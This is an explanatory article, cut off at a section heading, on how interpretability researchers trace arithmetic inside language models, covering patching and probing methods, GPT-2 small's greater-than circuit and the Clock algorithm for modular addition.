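# How language models add and compare numbers: from GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit to Llama and Claude

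## What is a mechanism in a language model, and how is it tested?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a passage of text and scores every possible next piece. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the scores fit what people write. Nobody programs such a model to add, yet many models complete "36+59=" with "95". Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies how the network produces such an answer internally. Arithmetic suits the field because nobody disputes the right answer and there are several quite different ways to reach it. Most of the work is on GPT-2 small, GPT-J, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Claude, along with tiny networks trained only on addition.

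Barez, Wu and colleagues' survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses "mechanism" to mean the way a model's internal values and the operations on them are organised to produce a particular behaviour. To find a mechanism, a researcher has to know which parts the model has and be able to distinguish those that produce the behaviour from those that are merely nearby.

### One sum on its way through a transformer

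All the language models listed above are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "36+59=" into the four tokens "36", "+", "59" and "=". A lookup table then gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, each vector has 4,096 entries.

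This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. For any one position, the rule is:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The final vector is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers added to it, so researchers can work out what each part contributed.

At first, the vector at "=" contains no information about 36 or 59. Only attention heads can bring it in, by copying information from earlier token positions to the current one. Each head scores every position for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current vector. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel, and GPT-J has 448 in total.

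The MLP, the feed-forward part of a layer, transforms the vector at each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and applies a fixed function to it, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which scales the fixed output vector that the neuron adds to the stream. For example, a neuron might be active only when the two numbers add up to more than 90, and its output vector might make the tokens "91" to "99" more likely.

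After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at "=" into logits, the scores for each possible next token before they are converted into probabilities. If "95" has the highest logit, the model gets the sum right. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced this route in Llama 3 8B. The first MLP processes the operands (the numbers to combine) at their own positions. A few attention heads then copy them to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and late layers raise the logit of the answer.

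### How models cut numbers into tokens

The route depends on the tokenizer. GPT-J has single tokens for whole numbers up to 361, Pythia-6.9B up to 557 and Llama 3.1 8B up to 999, according to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025). *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into Llama 3.1, describes the tokenizer as grouping digits in threes from the left, so that 1000 becomes "100" and "0". This fits a limit of 999, not the 1,000 that Nikankin and colleagues give for Llama 3. The grouping also means that the same token can stand for different amounts. The token "123" means 123 hundreds in 12345 and 123 thousands in 123456.

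Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 use one token per digit, according to Cacioli's *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) and *Benford's Curse* (2025). When these models add 36 and 59, they write the answer in two steps, "9" and then "5". The "9" is correct only because 6+9 passes ten, so the model has to account for the carry before it writes the ones digit. Llama 3 has to settle every digit of a three-digit result in one step, as *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) points out. Claude may resemble Llama. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) lengthened a number one digit at a time and measured each version with the token counter for two Claude models. The count rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits and so on, as it would if the digits were grouped in threes.

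Most experiments avoid these complications by using only numbers that fit into one token. Kantamneni and Tegmark, for instance, used operands from 0 to 99. A mechanism found under one tokenizer may not exist under another.

### Changing the inside and watching the answer

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that is enough to produce a behaviour. For "36+59=", a candidate circuit might contain only the few heads that bring 36 and 59 to the last position and the MLPs that raise the score of "95". Several tests help find and check such a circuit, and all of them interfere with the model while it runs.

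Patching replaces an internal activation with one from another prompt to see whether the output changes. For example, a researcher runs "36+59=" and saves the vector at the first operand, then runs "21+59=" and puts the saved vector in place of the new one. If the logit of "95" rises, the saved vector carried information about 36 that the rest of the model uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark measure the effect as the logit of the first prompt's answer after the patch minus its logit without the patch, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts.

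Activation patching can give different results depending on whether the patch restores an answer or breaks it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes restoring an answer, which tests whether a component is sufficient, from breaking one, which tests whether it is necessary. Suppose one head brings 36 to the last position and another brings 59. If we run the model on "21+17=" and restore only the first head's output from "36+59=", the model has 36 and 17, so it does not answer "95" and the head looks unimportant. If we instead run the model on "36+59=" and corrupt either head, the model loses the answer, so both heads look important. But if two heads both carried 36, corrupting one would do no harm, since the other could stand in for it, and both would look unimportant.

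Patching also reveals only the parts of the model that handle the difference between the two prompts. If both prompts are additions, patching won't find a head that detects the plus sign, but a comparison with "36×59=" can. Any result is evidence only about the kinds of prompt the researcher tried.

Path patching replaces an activation along only one chosen route through the model. An MLP in the middle of the model might raise the logit of "95" directly, or it might write something that a later MLP needs to raise it. Ordinary patching cannot separate these two effects, because changing an activation affects everything after it. With path patching, the researcher changes only that MLP's direct contribution to the logits and leaves its effect on later layers as it was. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) formalizes the method and credits earlier work on GPT-2 with introducing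 it.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average. If the model no longer answers "95" after one MLP is ablated, it needed that MLP in some way. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Averaging over many arithmetic prompts also keeps what all sums have in common and removes only what is specific to 36 and 59. Ablation can make a component look less important than it is, because other components sometimes compensate for its removal. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, this compensation offset about 70 percent of the lost effect.

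Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that a circuit reproduces when everything else is ablated. Nikankin and colleagues calculate it as

F = (N(circuit) − N(nothing)) / (N(full model) − N(nothing))

where N is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. "Nothing" is the model with every component set to its average. Suppose N is 0.2 with everything ablated, 0.92 with only the circuit intact and 1 for the full model. Then F is 0.72/0.8, or 0.9. Their circuit for Llama 3 8B reached 0.96 on average over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. That is a high score, though it does not mean that the circuit gets 96 sums in 100 right: wherever N falls below 1, some other token has overtaken the correct one. Faithfulness also leaves open whether a smaller circuit would do, and how the circuit computes its answer. Scores this high are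 unusual, too. Barez and colleagues put the typical circuit at 60 to 80 percent of the variation in behaviour.

### Reading the inside without changing it

Other methods observe the computation without changing it. The logit lens decodes an internal vector as if it were the final one, to show which tokens it would make most likely. Applied to the vector at "=" after each layer, it might show "95" rising from a low rank to the top over the last third of the model. Researchers also apply it to the output of a single head or neuron. The method assumes that vectors in the middle of the model are already in the format that the last step uses. Often they are not, so failing to find a token this way is weak evidence that the model hasn't computed it.

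A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal vectors. For this prompt, a researcher would collect vectors from thousands of other sums, fit weights that predict each answer, and check whether the same weights yield 95 here. Nikankin and colleagues used this method on Llama 3 8B with 1,000 possible answers. Their probes succeeded only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards, which shows roughly where the answer first becomes available.

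Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the vectors in a set vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary next most, and so on. If the vectors for the numbers 0 to 99 are spaced along the first direction in proportion to the numbers, with 36 a little over a third of the way from 0 to 99, then the vectors differ mainly by the size of the number.

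Reading a property out of a model's activations does not prove that the model uses it. A probe can pick up a by-product of earlier processing that no later layer uses, or something that is only correlated with the property. It can also succeed for trivial reasons. In Cacioli (2026), *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, the probe for a number's size fitted perfectly at every layer, but the paper discounts this result because a perfect fit is guaranteed with 4,096 entries per vector and only 26 numbers to tell apart. The study therefore pushed activations along the probe's direction and measured the effect on judgements of which quantity is larger. In early layers the effect was 4.1 times as large as that of random pushes. In later layers, where the vectors reflect size most clearly, it was only 1.2 times as large, so reading alone would have pointed to the wrong layers.

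*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to detect whether a column of a sum receives a carry, as the tens column does in 36+59. It then shifted the model's internal vector along the probe's direction until, by that measure, the vector looked like the opposite case. If that direction controlled the sum, removing the carry would change the answer from 95 to 85. The paper concludes that the direction is not enough on its own to control the model's answer, though carry information may still matter in some other form. To show that a model uses the information a probe detects, a researcher has to change that information and find that the answer changes to match.

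### Periods, and a Fourier transform over the whole numbers

Many results on numbers concern repeating patterns. A pattern's period is the distance after which it starts again. Last digits have period 10, since 6, 16, 26 and 36 all end in 6, and even and odd numbers alternate with period 2. The remainder after division by 10 is written "mod 10", so 36 mod 10 is 6.

A Fourier transform finds the periods in a list of values. Take one entry of a model's number vectors and write down its value for 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 999. To test for period 10, draw a smooth wave that rises and falls once every ten numbers, multiply each value by the height of the wave at that number, and add up the products. Suppose the entry is 1 for numbers ending in 6 and 0 for the rest. The wave has the same height at 6, at 16 and at 36, so the hundred products all push the total the same way. A wave of period 7 is high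 at some of these numbers and low at others, and the products nearly cancel. In symbols, the strength at period T is

S(T) = (Σ x(n) cos(2πn/T))² + (Σ x(n) sin(2πn/T))²

where x(n) is the value for the number n and Σ means "add up over all n". The sine and cosine are the same wave with different starting points, so that the pattern shows up wherever it begins. A chart of S against T has a spike at 10. This particular pattern also gives spikes at 5 and 2, because a wave that repeats every five or every two numbers repeats every ten as well. For a whole model, researchers add up the strengths over all the entries of the vectors. A part of a number's representation that repeats with a fixed period in this way is a Fourier feature.

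Spikes, like probes, need careful interpretation. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the larger spike at period 10, but a linear probe for the last digit stayed at chance on its vectors and scored 85 on the transformer's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The spike shows only that the average vector for numbers ending in 6, for example, differs from the average for numbers ending in 7. The individual vectors can be scattered so widely around those averages that the groups overlap.

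### Three ways for two models to share a mechanism

Researchers who say that two models add "in the same way" may mean any of three things. The models may use the same kinds of components, as when attention heads in both bring 36 and 59 to the last position and MLPs produce the answer. They may use the same representation, as when both store a number's last digit as a point on a circle. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), for example, claims that different language models start from highly consistent vectors for numbers. Or the models may follow the same algorithm, meaning the same steps from operands to answer.

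Two people can represent numbers the same way, as written digits, but add them with different algorithms. To add 36 and 59, one might work column by column and carry the one, while the other adds 60 to 36 and subtracts one. Someone who adds column by column on an abacus uses the first person's algorithm with a different representation.

Barez and colleagues draw a related distinction between weak universality, where models converge on an algorithm, and strong universality, where their representations converge too. They find more support for the weak kind. Networks can also share a representation without sharing an algorithm, although the labels suggest otherwise. Some small networks that learned addition place numbers on a circle but then add them by different procedures, called the Clock and Pizza algorithms. To tell such procedures apart, an experimenter has to find sums for which they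 would produce different internal values or different mistakes.

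## How does GPT-2 small choose a later year?

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI published in 2019. It has 12 layers, 144 attention heads and about 117 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and it was not trained specifically to do mathematics. Yet after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it continues with a later year, such as "33" or "45". *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) traced this behaviour to seven attention heads and four MLPs in the later layers. This was the first detailed circuit for a mathematical ability in a language model trained on ordinary text, and other researchers have since re-examined it with newer methods.

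### The prompts and the two measures

Every prompt follows the template "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX is the century and YY the start year within it. The noun is one of 120 things that can have a duration, such as a dynasty, a treaty or a pilgrimage. A correct continuation is any two-digit number greater than YY. The model therefore has only one number to work from and has to favour a whole range of answers, whereas later work on larger models examines how they pick the larger of two given numbers.

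Tokenization limited the choice of years. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps frequent strings whole and splits rarer ones, so "1732" becomes "17" and "32", while "1700" and the years of the twentieth century are single tokens. The token "17" followed by "00" therefore never occurs in ordinary text, and "00" could not be a natural answer, so Hanna and colleagues removed all single-token years. They also dropped the lowest and highest remaining start year in each century so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer. For the main test they drew 10,000 prompts from 768 usable years between 1000 and 1899.

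They scored the model with two formulas, in which p(y) is the probability of the two-digit answer y:

probability difference = Σ p(y) over y > YY − Σ p(y) over y ≤ YY

cutoff sharpness = p(YY+1) − p(YY−1)

Suppose the start year is 1732 and the model gives 88% of its probability to the years 33 to 99, 6% to the years up to 32, and 6% to other tokens. The probability difference is then 88% − 6% = 82%. GPT-2's average was 81.7%, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points, so it did much worse on some prompts than on others. A model that always answered "99" would get a perfect probability difference without using the start year. Cutoff sharpness guards against this because it is high only if the probability jumps right at the start year. GPT-2 averaged 6.0%, which is small partly because the probability is spread over many valid years.

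GPT-2's most likely answer was valid for every prompt, and 98.6% of its five most likely answers were valid. However, its probabilities fall off some 15 to 20 years after the start year, so they do not follow a pure greater-than rule. Hanna and colleagues attribute the drop to how long wars and dynasties usually last in the training text.

### From the answer back to the start year

Hanna and colleagues found the circuit with path patching. They took the replacement activations from a second set of prompts in which the start year always ends in 01, as in "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". After 1701, the years 02 to 32 are all valid. If a component helps to rule these years out after 1732, replacing its activations with those from the 01 prompt raises the probability of those years and lowers the score.

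They worked backwards from the output, first testing each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs for a direct effect on the logits. The largest effects came from MLPs 8 to 11, the last four in the model (layers are numbered from 0), and from head 9.1 (head 1 in layer 9).

The MLPs need the start year at the final "17", and only attention heads can bring it there. Hanna and colleagues looked for these heads by patching the routes into each MLP. MLP 11 depended mostly on the three MLPs before it, and MLP 10 mostly on MLPs 8 and 9. MLP 9 depended on MLP 8 and head 9.1. MLP 8 depended on six heads, 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. These six and 9.1 are the attention heads in the circuit.

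The captions of two figures in the paper name heads 7.11 and 8.10, which look like 7.10 and 8.11 with the head numbers swapped. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) both add head 6.1 to the list of seven.

The circuit's heads attend from the last position mostly to the start-year token. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits the matrices that set these attention weights into separate directions, and several directions in head 9.1 favour that token. When Hanna and colleagues applied the logit lens to the heads' outputs, the start year was the most favoured token in the vocabulary. So when the start year is 1732, the heads write something close to "32" into the last position, which would be a wrong answer. The MLPs have to turn it into a preference for 33 and later.

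Earlier in the model, MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 build the vector that the later heads copy by processing the start-year token's initial vector. Corrupting the content that the later heads copy destroyed the circuit's performance, while corrupting the inputs that determine where those heads attend reduced it by only 15%. Attention still matters somewhat, because the weight on the start-year position varies with the year and is low for 01.

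The four MLPs have different roles. Hanna and colleagues used the logit lens to see which years' logits each MLP raises for each start year. They also patched each MLP's direct route to the logits separately from its indirect routes through later MLPs.

| MLP | What its output favours | Drop in performance, direct route patched | Drop in performance, indirect routes patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | a diagonal band that follows the start year | 14% | 39% |
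| 9 | years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | roughly the first 50 years after the start year | not given separately | no later MLP to act through |

MLP 8 mainly prepares input for MLPs 9, 10 and 11. MLP 10 has the largest direct effect of these three, and MLP 11 adds something like a maximum duration for the event. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the three compute greater-than together, in steps.

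### How well the circuit stands up to testing

To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues let the true prompt reach the logits only along the circuit's routes and fed in the 01 prompt everywhere else. This is a demanding test because most of the model then favours wrong answers, and even the circuit's own MLPs get part of their input from components outside the circuit. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's score, and the cutoff sharpness rose to 8%. A larger version, which includes the early components at the start-year position, scored 71.5%.

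Hanna and colleagues then reversed the arrangement, giving the circuit the 01 prompt and the rest of the model the true prompt. The probability difference fell to −36.6%. A negative score would be expected if the circuit now passes on "01" and the model favours the years soon after it, most of which come before the true start year. They also tried other circuits of similar size and location. These did very badly when they contained no unbroken route from the start year through the heads and MLPs, and they improved with each component they shared with the original.

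The two sets of prompts differ only in the start year, so these tests would miss a component that merely helps establish that a two-digit year should come next.

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats GPT-2 small as a graph of about 32,000 connections between components and goes through them from the output back to the input. At each connection, it substitutes the activation from the 01 prompt. If the model's behaviour changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection. One run kept 68 connections, all of which were in the manual circuit and which covered all five of its component types. When Conmy and colleagues rebuilt the manual circuit in the same format, it had 262 connections and scored 72% on a sample of 100 prompts, against 84%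 for the full model.

This agreement depends on the settings. Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold and measured how well ACDC separated the manual circuit's connections from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is roughly what guessing would give. ACDC scored 0.853 when it tracked the change in all the model's output probabilities, but only 0.461 when it tracked the probability difference. The run with 68 connections used the probability difference, so its agreement with the manual circuit depended partly on a well-chosen threshold. Conmy and colleagues warn that circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard, because they probably include unnecessary connections and miss some important ones.

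Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put the greater-than circuit through three strict statistical tests, and it failed all of them. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. The greater-than circuit was unlikely to pass because it scores about nine points lower on average. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the rest of the model's scores still vary with the full model's scores from prompt to prompt. They did, so some information relevant to the task lies outside the circuit. For the minimality test, Shi and colleagues added random connections to the circuit, measured the effect of removing them again, and compared it with the effect of removing the circuit's own connections. At least one of the circuit's own connections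 was unnecessary. Circuits from real language models were still far better than random parts of the network. The tests are evidence against the greater-than circuit as a complete and minimal account, but not against its main components.

The choice of heads seems less settled than the choice of MLPs. The contextual-decomposition paper kept all 12 of GPT-2's MLPs, which raised the manual circuit's score from 0.727 to 0.768. Heads chosen by the paper's own algorithm scored about the same, 0.761. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports another circuit that performs comparably to the manual one. Random circuits of the same size, built from the remaining components, had a negative probability difference on average.

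DistilGPT-2, a compressed model trained to imitate GPT-2, has half as many layers. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) reports that it keeps 87.7% of the greater-than circuit's performance even though it has no layers 9 to 11. But the paper's list of six circuit heads differs from that of Hanna and colleagues, so the result is better evidence that a shallower network can do the task than of what happened to this particular circuit.

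### How the MLPs turn one year into a range

Hanna and colleagues could not say conclusively how the MLPs get from "32" to "33 and later". They first looked for helpful structure in the MLPs' input by applying principal component analysis to the vectors that enter MLP 8 on 97 prompts, one for each start year from 02 to 98. Plotted along the two main directions, the years lie in order on a curve. The output of head 7.10 shows the same order, but the output of head 7.8, which is not in the circuit, does not. The initial vectors of the two-digit tokens are already in order, except that 02 to 09 form a separate cluster, so the heads only have to merge the two groups and copy them to the last position.

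When Hanna and colleagues removed the directions they had found, performance hardly changed. They also used a method called LEACE to erase from the heads' output everything a linear probe could use to predict the start year, and the probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. Still, an ordered layout would be a natural basis for a comparison, and in a small network trained on modular addition, such order appears only when the network begins to generalize. In GPT-2 small, the order may be mostly a by-product that the MLPs do not need, or the MLPs may use the start year in a form that no linear probe can detect. The experiments do not show which explanation is right.

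The neurons inside the MLPs gave a clearer result. Hanna and colleagues studied MLP 10, the one with the largest direct effect, by patching each of its 3,072 neurons separately. Most had almost no effect. The contribution of the others to the logit of an answer y is

Σ a(YY) × w(y)

where the sum runs over the neurons, a(YY) is a neuron's activation for that start year and w(y) is the fixed amount by which it raises or lowers y. The activation can strengthen or weaken a neuron's effect but cannot change which answers the neuron raises relative to others. The correct set of answers, however, is different for every start year. No single neuron can therefore compute greater-than.

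Several neurons together can favor later years. For example, one neuron could be active for start years ending in 30 or higher and lower the scores of answers 00 to 29, while a second is active from 60 on and lowers the scores of 30 to 59. If the start year is 1732, only the first neuron is active, so the scores of answers below 30 drop. If it is 1760, both are active, and the scores of all answers below 60 drop. Two neurons make only a rough comparison, and more would make it finer.

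The real neurons are less regular. The third most important one contributes nothing for start years between about 10 and 50 and shows a distinct pattern for the other start years. The fourth always raises later years. The tenth lowers every answer for about the last ten start years, when few valid answers remain. Added together, the top ten still give an imperfect greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 give a much sharper one. The logit lens ignores a rescaling step just before the logits, so Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with path patching and found the same patterns at a different scale.

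Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, also studied MLP 10. They trained a transcoder, a wider replacement layer that learns to imitate an MLP's output while keeping few of its units active. Their transcoder had 24,576 of these units, called features, which is eight times the number of neurons in the MLP. Using 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", they found that the important MLP 10 features receive their input through head 9.1, which confirms that part of the circuit. They also found this link without running any prompts, by using the weights to trace the features' strongest inputs back through head 9.1 to the vocabulary. Two-digit numbers ranked near the top, although they make up only 100 of more than 50,000 tokens.

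Each of the three features whose activity varied most across the prompts is active for a certain range of start years. It raises the scores of years after that range and lowers the scores of years before it. The neurons suggest the same sort of computation, but less clearly. When Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the most variable units in MLP 10 and set the others to zero, features performed better than the same number of neurons, as long as they kept fewer than 24. Adding the 24th feature caused a sharp drop because it raises the scores of all years about equally, and performance recovered when they left it out. Even with all its features, the transcoder did not match the original MLP, so this description is approximate.

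### Prompts that use the circuit, and prompts that should not

To see whether the circuit works beyond one sentence template, Hanna and colleagues tested it on other prompts that call for a larger number. When the prompt gives an event's start year and then breaks off at "and ended in the year 17", the year circuit alone recovered 98.8% of the model's performance. For "The price of that [luxury good] ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17", it recovered 88.9%. For a bare list, "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17", it recovered 67.8%. The model also used MLP 7 and heads 6.1 and 7.11 for the list, and adding these raised the figure to 90.3%. The price result is consistent with *Beyond Patching* (2026), which compared 12 GPT-2 tasks and put the year and price versions of greater-than in a single group.

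GPT-2 bypasses the circuit on some prompts and relies on other heads and MLPs instead. After "17YY is smaller than 17", which requires the same comparison, it always repeats YY. After "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", where the answer should be "05", it often adds one to the last number. In a falling list such as "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16", it spreads its probability roughly evenly above and below YY.

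Two further prompts show the opposite error, in which the circuit is active when it should not be. The answer has to be smaller than YY in "The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", and also in "The [noun] lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7", since years BC count down. GPT-2 uses the same circuit to favour larger numbers in both cases, and the circuit recovered over 90% of this wrong behaviour. Patching the circuit's components improved the model's score on these tasks.

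GPT-2 also seems to choose larger numbers by default. Hanna and colleagues gave it lists of random four-digit numbers that shared their first two digits, where any continuation would be reasonable. After a short list, the model mostly continued with a number larger than the last one. The share of smaller numbers rose gradually as the lists got longer, reaching half only at 20 numbers. The greater-than circuit was responsible for this preference too.

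### Memorized answers or a general rule?

Hanna and colleagues place the circuit somewhere between memorization and general mathematical ability. It could be a memorized lookup table, in which the heads bring "32" to the last position and the MLPs raise the probability of the answers that training has associated with 32. None of the experiments rules this out. The model's representations of the years are laid out in order, which would suggest general knowledge of numbers if the model used that order, but experiments failed to show that it does. GPT-2 also can't handle "less than" or "equal to", although we would expect a model with a general grasp of order to do so.

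But a table of memorized sentences could not explain why the same components work for wars, prices and lists. GPT-2 has to detect that a larger number should follow, which it does imperfectly, and find the number that sets the limit. Hanna and colleagues argue that even if the final step is only retrieval, the retrieval mechanism is sophisticated.

The work on neurons and transcoders supports this middle position. A plain table would have a separate entry for each start year, but GPT-2's neurons and transcoder features respond to whole ranges of start years, so the same components handle neighbouring years. A more decisive test is difficult because the task has only 97 possible start years. All of them are common numbers in ordinary text, so none is unfamiliar enough for a rule to succeed where a table would fail.

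The circuit's mistakes may come from its use of parts that also continue sequences. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) studied how GPT-2 small continues series of numerals, number words and months. One prompt says that three people were born in February, March and April and leaves a fourth person's birth month blank. The model used head 9.1 and MLP 9 for all three kinds of series. Removing head 9.1 from the circuit cut performance by 35% for numerals, 28% for number words and 43% for months, and removing MLP 9 cut it by more than 90%. Both components are also in the greater-than circuit, so that circuit is at least partly made of general parts for moving forward in a sequence.

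Lan and colleagues identify head 9.1 as a successor head, which turns an item into the next one in its sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found such heads in several families of models. In one they studied closely, in Pythia-1.4B, the weights raise the scores of later items in a sequence more than those of earlier ones, whatever the prompt. If head 9.1 in GPT-2 small has the same bias, the greater-than circuit has a built-in bias towards larger numbers, which would fit its errors on years BC and on random lists. This remains a conjecture for GPT-2 small, because Gould and colleagues made their detailed measurements in Pythia.

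## How do small transformers learn to add on a circle?

GPT-2 small learned to compare years as a by-product of predicting text, and nobody has fully worked out how its MLPs do it. A network trained only on one arithmetic task is easier to analyze. The usual task is modular addition, which means adding numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Hours on a clock add modulo 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1.

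### A network that generalizes late

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Each input has three tokens, a, b and "=", and the network gives its answer at "=". The network has four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons, and it first converts each number to a learned vector of 128 entries. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible input pairs for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and tested it on the rest.

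The network soon got every training sum right but failed on most of the others, as it would if it had memorized the training sums. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose steeply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this sudden late generalization grokking. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small transformers trained on similar tasks.

### Adding angles: the Clock algorithm

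Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights that the trained network places numbers on circles and adds their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues later named this procedure the Clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023).

The algorithm starts from a whole number k, the frequency, and the modulus P. Each number n gets the angle wn, where w = 2πk/P. The angle makes k full turns as n goes from 0 to P, so the pattern has a period of P/k. The network's first step is to turn each operand into the point on the circle at its angle:

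a → (cos wa, sin wa), b → (cos wb, sin wb)

The second step multiplies coordinates of the two points to get the point for the sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The third step compares that point with the point for each possible answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The logit of c is proportional to this last value, which reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a+b or differs from it by a multiple of P. The model therefore finds the remainder without dividing.

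For 5+4 modulo 7 with k = 1, each number is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°, further round than the one before. The number 5 sits at 257.1°, with coordinates (−0.223, −0.975), and 4 sits at 205.7°, with coordinates (−0.901, −0.434). The second step gives

cos: (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223

sin: (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

This is the point at 102.9°, which is two sevenths of a turn and belongs to the number 2.

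With one frequency, however, the right answer has only a small lead over its neighbours. Modulo 7, the answers 1 and 3 score 0.62 against 1 for the right answer. Modulo 113, the neighbours would score 0.998, and a little noise could put one of them first. Other frequencies arrange the numbers in a different order around the circle, so an answer that is close at one frequency is usually far away at another:

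| Answer c to 5+4 modulo 7 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The waves reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues' network used only five of the 56 frequencies available modulo 113 (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If each had a weight of 1, the right answer would score 5 and its immediate neighbours about −2.

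The second step requires multiplying one operand's coordinates by the other's. Attention can do this because a head multiplies each vector it copies by an attention weight. If the weight depends on a and the vector on b, the result contains a product of the two. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, two of the four heads computed approximate products of this kind, and the other two mainly enlarged the operands' vectors.

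The Clock can also multiply if each number is relabeled with an exponent. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For instance, 5 × 4 becomes 3⁵ × 3⁴ = 3⁹, which leaves the same remainder as 3³, namely 6. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that learned modular multiplication by running the Clock on such exponents.

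### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues first looked for periodic patterns. A Fourier transform of the number vectors showed six frequencies with non-negligible strength, and later parts of the network used five of them. As the inputs a and b varied, one head's attention weights repeated with frequency 35 and one neuron's activation with frequency 42.

Nanda and colleagues looked next at the weights that lead from the neurons to the logits. Ten directions describe these weights almost perfectly, one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies. What remains has less than 0.55% of the original size. They then measured how strongly the MLP's activations point along each direction for every pair (a, b). For the cosine direction at frequency 14, the result was

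44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb)

which is very nearly 44 times the formula for cos(w(a+b)) in the Clock's second step. Across the ten directions, the Clock's formulas accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation. A weighted sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) accounted for 95% of the variation in all the logits, well over a million values.

Most neurons also depend mainly on a single frequency. For 433 of the 512, a formula containing only sines and cosines of one frequency and their products accounts for more than 85% of the variation in activation.

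The ablations test whether the network depends on these patterns by measuring changes in its loss, which is lower when the network gives the right answer more probability. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, which suggests the rest was noise. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. When they deleted the ten directions from the MLP's output, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than guessing at random.

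This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the greater-than circuit, partly because the task is so small that researchers can check every possible input. But while Nanda and colleagues knew what went into the MLP and what came out, they didn't know how the neurons computed the output from the input.

### What happens during the long plateau

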